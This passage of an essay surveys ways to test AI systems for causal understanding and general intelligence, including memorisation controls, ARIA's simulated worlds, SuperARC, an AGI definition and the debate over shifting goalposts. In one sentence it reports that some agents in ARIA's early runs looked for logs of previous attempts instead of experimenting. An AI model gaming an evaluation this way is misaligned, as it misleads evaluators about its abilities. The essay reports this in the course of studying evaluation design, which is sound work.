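A model that has seen a test's answers can pass without the ability being tested, so the answers should be absent from its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to separate memory from judgement by disguising names. A 20-billion-parameter open model saw pairs of rival theories and had to say which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's ether theory did not. It scored 87% with the original names and 48% with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model was behaving as though it was recalling the answers. But two of the five pairs were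 made up, and its score on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The model can't have remembered made-up episodes, so the original names must also have contained useful hints, which means that disguising a question can remove legitimate information as well as cues to remembered answers.

A test of the third sense of causal understanding, discovery by experiment, should also be impossible to pass without intervening. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five simulated worlds with invented laws. Each world has around five rules to discover and three to six instruments. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in the world designed around causes, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither model found more than three rules. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts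 instead of experimenting, so ARIA had to isolate each run from the others.

Controls for shortcuts show how well a system can do on a test without the ability being tested. Two examples are the simple classifier on CLadder and scrambling the feedback from the gene and molecule experiments.

A human baseline shows how often people with an ability pass a test of it, and so how strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks that ability. It can also reveal faulty questions, on which a failure is no evidence against a model. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists rechecked 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests and found physics errors in only 12. The other problems included ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. In a separate test of 50 unpublished research problems, covered in the Russian article *GPT-6-Astra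 решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), physicists rejected several of GPT-6 Astra's answers, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. After corrections, the model had solved 49 of the 50.

Evaluators should fix the cost and the harness in advance, because extra attempts can make up for a lack of ability. ARIA counts only the best of each model's three runs in a world and doesn't penalise wrong rules. An agent that solves a world in 30% of its runs would therefore be credited with solving it 66% of the time, and an agent could submit many guesses without penalty. The scores still allow comparisons between models, but they overstate each model's reliability.

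Finally, a strong test changes the rules after the system has learned them. Suppose an agent has found that the blicket machine needs two blickets to light up, and that A and B are blickets but C isn't. We then tell it that one blicket is now enough. An agent with a causal model knows at once that A alone will light the machine and C alone won't. An agent that remembers only that A and B together light it has to start experimenting again. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a related test, which separately examines whether a model can infer unfamiliar physical laws, formulate them, make predictions and review its work. Zhang also registers the procedure in advance so that testers can't change the standard after seeing the answers.

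The table compares the main kinds of test by these features.

| Kind of test | New answers | Must experiment | Shortcuts controlled | Human baseline | Cost and harness fixed | Rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written causal questions | Partly | No | Seldom | Seldom | Mostly | Seldom |
| Altered problems and puzzles | Partly | No | Partly | Seldom | Mostly | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Harness only | Partly |
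| Simulated systems with hidden causes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly | Seldom |
| Studies of model internals | Partly | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Open mathematical problems | Yes | No | Yes, with proof checkers | People had failed | Seldom | No |
| Experimental research | Yes, if unpublished | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

No kind of test has every feature, but simulated systems would be the easiest to improve, because their designers could recruit human players and change one mechanism halfway through a test.

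### Speed of learning

Some researchers have proposed general measures of intelligence instead of tests of one ability. The best known is from Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is a poor measure because developers can increase it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million, the first is more intelligent. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

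On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree and is always relative to a range of tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Chollet uses human tasks as the reference because he thinks they are the only range we can meaningfully assess. His tests assume only the basic ideas he thinks people are born with, like those in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

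Language models fit this scheme badly because they have read more than anyone could in a lifetime. Chollet wrote that such a test is not suitable for systems that have more built-in knowledge than it assumes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count the training that came before a game, so GPT-6 Astra's low move counts show only that the trained model learns new games quickly, not that its whole history of learning was efficient. But the trained model's learning speed is the relevant measure for predicting how many experiments it will need in a laboratory.

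*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that such tests may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. A slow learner that eventually found the cause of Alzheimer's disease would matter more than a quick one that only mastered games.

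### The shortest program

Hector Zenil and colleagues designed SuperARC to test AI models without comparing them with people. It tests whether a model can find a short program that reproduces some data and predicts what comes next. For the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, a program that prints these six numbers reproduces them perfectly but can't continue the sequence. The program "square each whole number in turn" stays the same length however long the sequence gets, and predicts that the next number is 49. Zenil similarly sees science as the discovery of short descriptions for things that once looked random.

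King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models generally gave nothing better than the "print" kind of answer. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The researchers suggest that developers optimise models for human-centred tests, so the models appear more intelligent without being so.

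The odd ranking has other possible explanations. A "print" program is certain to reproduce the data, so a model trained to avoid mistakes may choose it even when it could find the rule. Versions can also differ in how long they reason before answering. The ranking would be more convincing if it persisted when every version had the same instructions, reasoning budget and tools. Newer models have improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to find hidden rules.

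Even a perfect score on SuperARC would not show causal understanding. Two machines can produce identical records even though fixing X changes Y in only one of them. The shortest description of the records is the same for both machines, so finding it would not show which machine produced them. To test for causal understanding, SuperARC would have to let the model intervene on whatever produces the data.

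Zenil has since become somewhat more favourable to deep learning. He told Nautilus that its supporters were more right than he had first believed, and that models seem to compress "a model of the world" and do some very basic abstract reasoning. He attributes part of the models' recent success in mathematics to the symbolic tools that developers connect to them.

### An average over ten abilities

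*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and scores each out of 10, so that a system with 100 points is an AGI. The areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

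"A Definition of AGI" scores models out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show which abilities a model lacks.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new loses only 10 points, although it probably couldn't be generally intelligent. The definition partly avoids this problem, since only a score of 100 counts as AGI and a system without lasting memory can't reach it. But the objection shows that a system scoring 90 may not be close to AGI in any useful sense.

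Causal discovery hardly appears on the list. The closest items are finding the principles behind a phenomenon and inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and both are small parts of on-the-spot reasoning. A system could therefore gain dozens of points without getting better at choosing experiments. The framework also deliberately leaves out superhuman ability, so it can't measure progress beyond the level of an educated adult.

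### Training on the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be an AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* reproduces an earlier interview in which he asked whether a system could invent Go rather than just play it. Elon Musk replied that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so the relativity test would identify a superintelligence, according to NewsNowGr's Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

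Success would be strong evidence, because a system that could only repeat its training text would have almost no chance of passing. But it is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, using a filter to remove later text. Knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model. Old books can have modern introductions, and some archive records have the wrong date.

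*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checking for such leaks by asking a model about 2,344 historical events. If the model can accurately describe events after its cutoff, its training data includes later text. The check can't catch every leak, because a correct answer about an earlier event may come from either a text of the time or a modern account.

So far these models are far from making a scientific discovery. Levine and colleagues gave talkie, which should have no knowledge of digital computers, a few examples of Python code and asked it to write more. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Its best result, a small but real generalisation, was turning a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

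Failure at this stage is very weak evidence about what machines can discover, because even a promising method would almost certainly fail the test with a model as small as Talkie. Talkie's training text is also full of scanning errors, and much larger models trained on modern text failed at many things a few years ago.

It would be easier to disguise old discoveries and give them to a modern model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, does this by turning landmark ideas into puzzles without their usual terms. Special relativity would be a poor choice because the model may recognise it even in disguise. In the study that disguised pairs of theories, the model picked special relativity over Lorentz's ether every time, even without the names. Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, suggests using a recent discovery that the model can't yet know about.

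Asking an AI to derive general relativity would also test its imagination, not only its ability to find causes in data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that Einstein had almost no reason in the data to replace Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a system that only tries to reduce its prediction errors would also have proposed a planet. In his view, Einstein's decisive step was to imagine someone in free fall, who would not feel gravity.

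But Einstein had published that idea by 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could read it. The text would also give it a reason to look for a new theory, even without new data, because Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. The 1911 cutoff therefore makes the test easier than it sounds, though still extremely hard.

Reproducing a past medical discovery would be a better test of causal understanding. In 1913, many doctors thought that pellagra, a disease common in the American South, was an infection. Joseph Goldberger then showed that poor diet caused it, partly by changing what people ate in orphanages and a prison. To pass, a model trained only on text up to 1913 would have to doubt the leading explanation and propose the right trial, and testers would already know roughly what that trial would find. They could repeat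 the test with twenty discoveries rather than rely on one.

### Signals for each kind of causal understanding

The best evidence of progress in answering causal questions would be high accuracy on new questions where simple classifiers score no better than chance. The model should also identify questions the data can't settle, and reach the same conclusion when testers replace the labels with ones that carry no relevant information. It should do this when a user asks for ordinary business advice, not only when the prompt mentions causation.

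An internal causal model should let a system predict the results of interventions it has never seen, including combinations of interventions. If researchers change the network's representation of one variable, the network's predictions should change for that variable's effects but not for its causes. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the study of planetary orbits, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that we know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well but need a way to test whether it has understood. The most practical test of understanding available is probably to change the rules after the system has learned them.

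An AI system would show progress in discovery if it proposed a cause that appears in neither the literature nor the data it received, and made a prediction that an independent experiment confirmed. The prediction matters because a theory can be built to fit known results. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the example of general relativity, which explained the known shift in Mercury's orbit and then correctly predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight.

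In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a theory of quantum gravity developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the calculations are right, physicists already knew these formulas and many wrong theories could be made to match them, so a confirmed new prediction would be far stronger evidence.

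Laboratories where a model controls the equipment would make such tests easier to run. The News International describes a group at Yale University that lets Claude control laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collect the data. Claude can do in one night what would take people a week. The task is narrow, but researchers could hide an unexpected influence in a similar experiment and see whether the model finds it.

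### Signals of superintelligence

Most of these signals could come from a system no better than a competent scientist, so they wouldn't establish superintelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio criticised, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) describe three tiers of evidence. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, lists them as basic literacy and conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few humans reach it.

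This supports Musk's objection that rediscovering general relativity is too much to ask of a human-level system. But one such success would not establish superintelligence, because it would be in only one field. AlphaFold, for example, was already far better than people at one scientific task.

The clearest sign of progress would be an AI system discovering new causal laws in several unrelated fields faster than the best human teams, with other laboratories confirming them. Suppose the system and the best teams each get 20 unexplained phenomena from medicine, ecology and materials science, and can run 200 experiments. If both explain four, the system is at the level of leading scientists. If the system explains fifteen, and its explanations correctly predict the results of later experiments, it is well beyond them. The limit on experiments matters because a company could otherwise win by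 running thousands of copies of a mediocre system.

People would also have to leave the important choices to the system. The test with unpublished physics problems applied known methods to questions with checkable answers. According to the Russian article, models are still worse at choosing a significant problem and recognising when to change direction. A superintelligent scientist would have to be better than people at both of these too.

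### Results that would count against progress

We should lower our estimate of how much AI systems have advanced if models that beat people at unfamiliar games keep stopping after they find the first of two causes in simulated repairs, even with the same memory features they had in the games and enough experiments to find both. We should also lower it if high scores disappear whenever designers change a rule, or stay high when testers scramble the results of the experiments.

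In real research, it would count against progress if other laboratories couldn't reproduce most of the findings that companies announce, or if the crucial idea usually turned out to come from unpublished human work. The most informative failure would be a lasting gap between fields. If several more generations of models proved many new theorems but identified no confirmed causes in biology or economics, despite access to laboratories and data, that would support the view that current methods are missing something.

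A low score on a brand-new exam is much weaker evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, leaves out any question that a leading model answered correctly during testing, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Leading models were therefore bound to score badly at first, whatever their abilities. How quickly later models improve on such an exam is stronger evidence.

### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

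People who think AI is advancing quickly often complain that sceptics name a task and, once a machine can do it, name a harder one. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on the *Nature* commentary, quotes the commentary's charge that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" are dogma, not science.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that the commentary itself changed the standard by redefining AGI. He accuses its supporters of confusing good performance on particular tasks with intelligence as a whole. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 calls the charge against sceptics "too quick" for a different reason. People may sincerely have thought that a task required understanding and learned only from a machine's success that it didn't, just as climbers sometimes reach what looked like the top and find that the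 mountain continues.

We can use the rule for weighing results to judge when it is fair to give a test less weight. In the invented example, passing the strict test raised our belief to 93% because only 5% of models without the ability could pass. If we then discover that half of them can, the same pass should leave our belief at only 58% (70 out of 120). Giving the test less weight is fair in that case, as it was when a simple classifier did well on CLadder. It is unfair if our only reason to think models without the ability can pass is that a machine has just passed. A sceptic should be able to explain how the machine passed without the ability, and name a related task that it will therefore fail.

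Optimists who announce AGI after one good score should likewise say which later failures would make them withdraw the claim. Declaring AGI can also have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an October 2025 agreement, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI declares it has reached AGI, and that an expert panel must verify the declaration.

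Both sides can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the tests beforehand. Marcus did so in his bet with Brundage. He and researchers who are much more worried about rapid progress also co-wrote the definition that divides AGI into ten areas. Their agreement makes it harder for any of them to change the standard later without explaining why, though it doesn't make the definition right.
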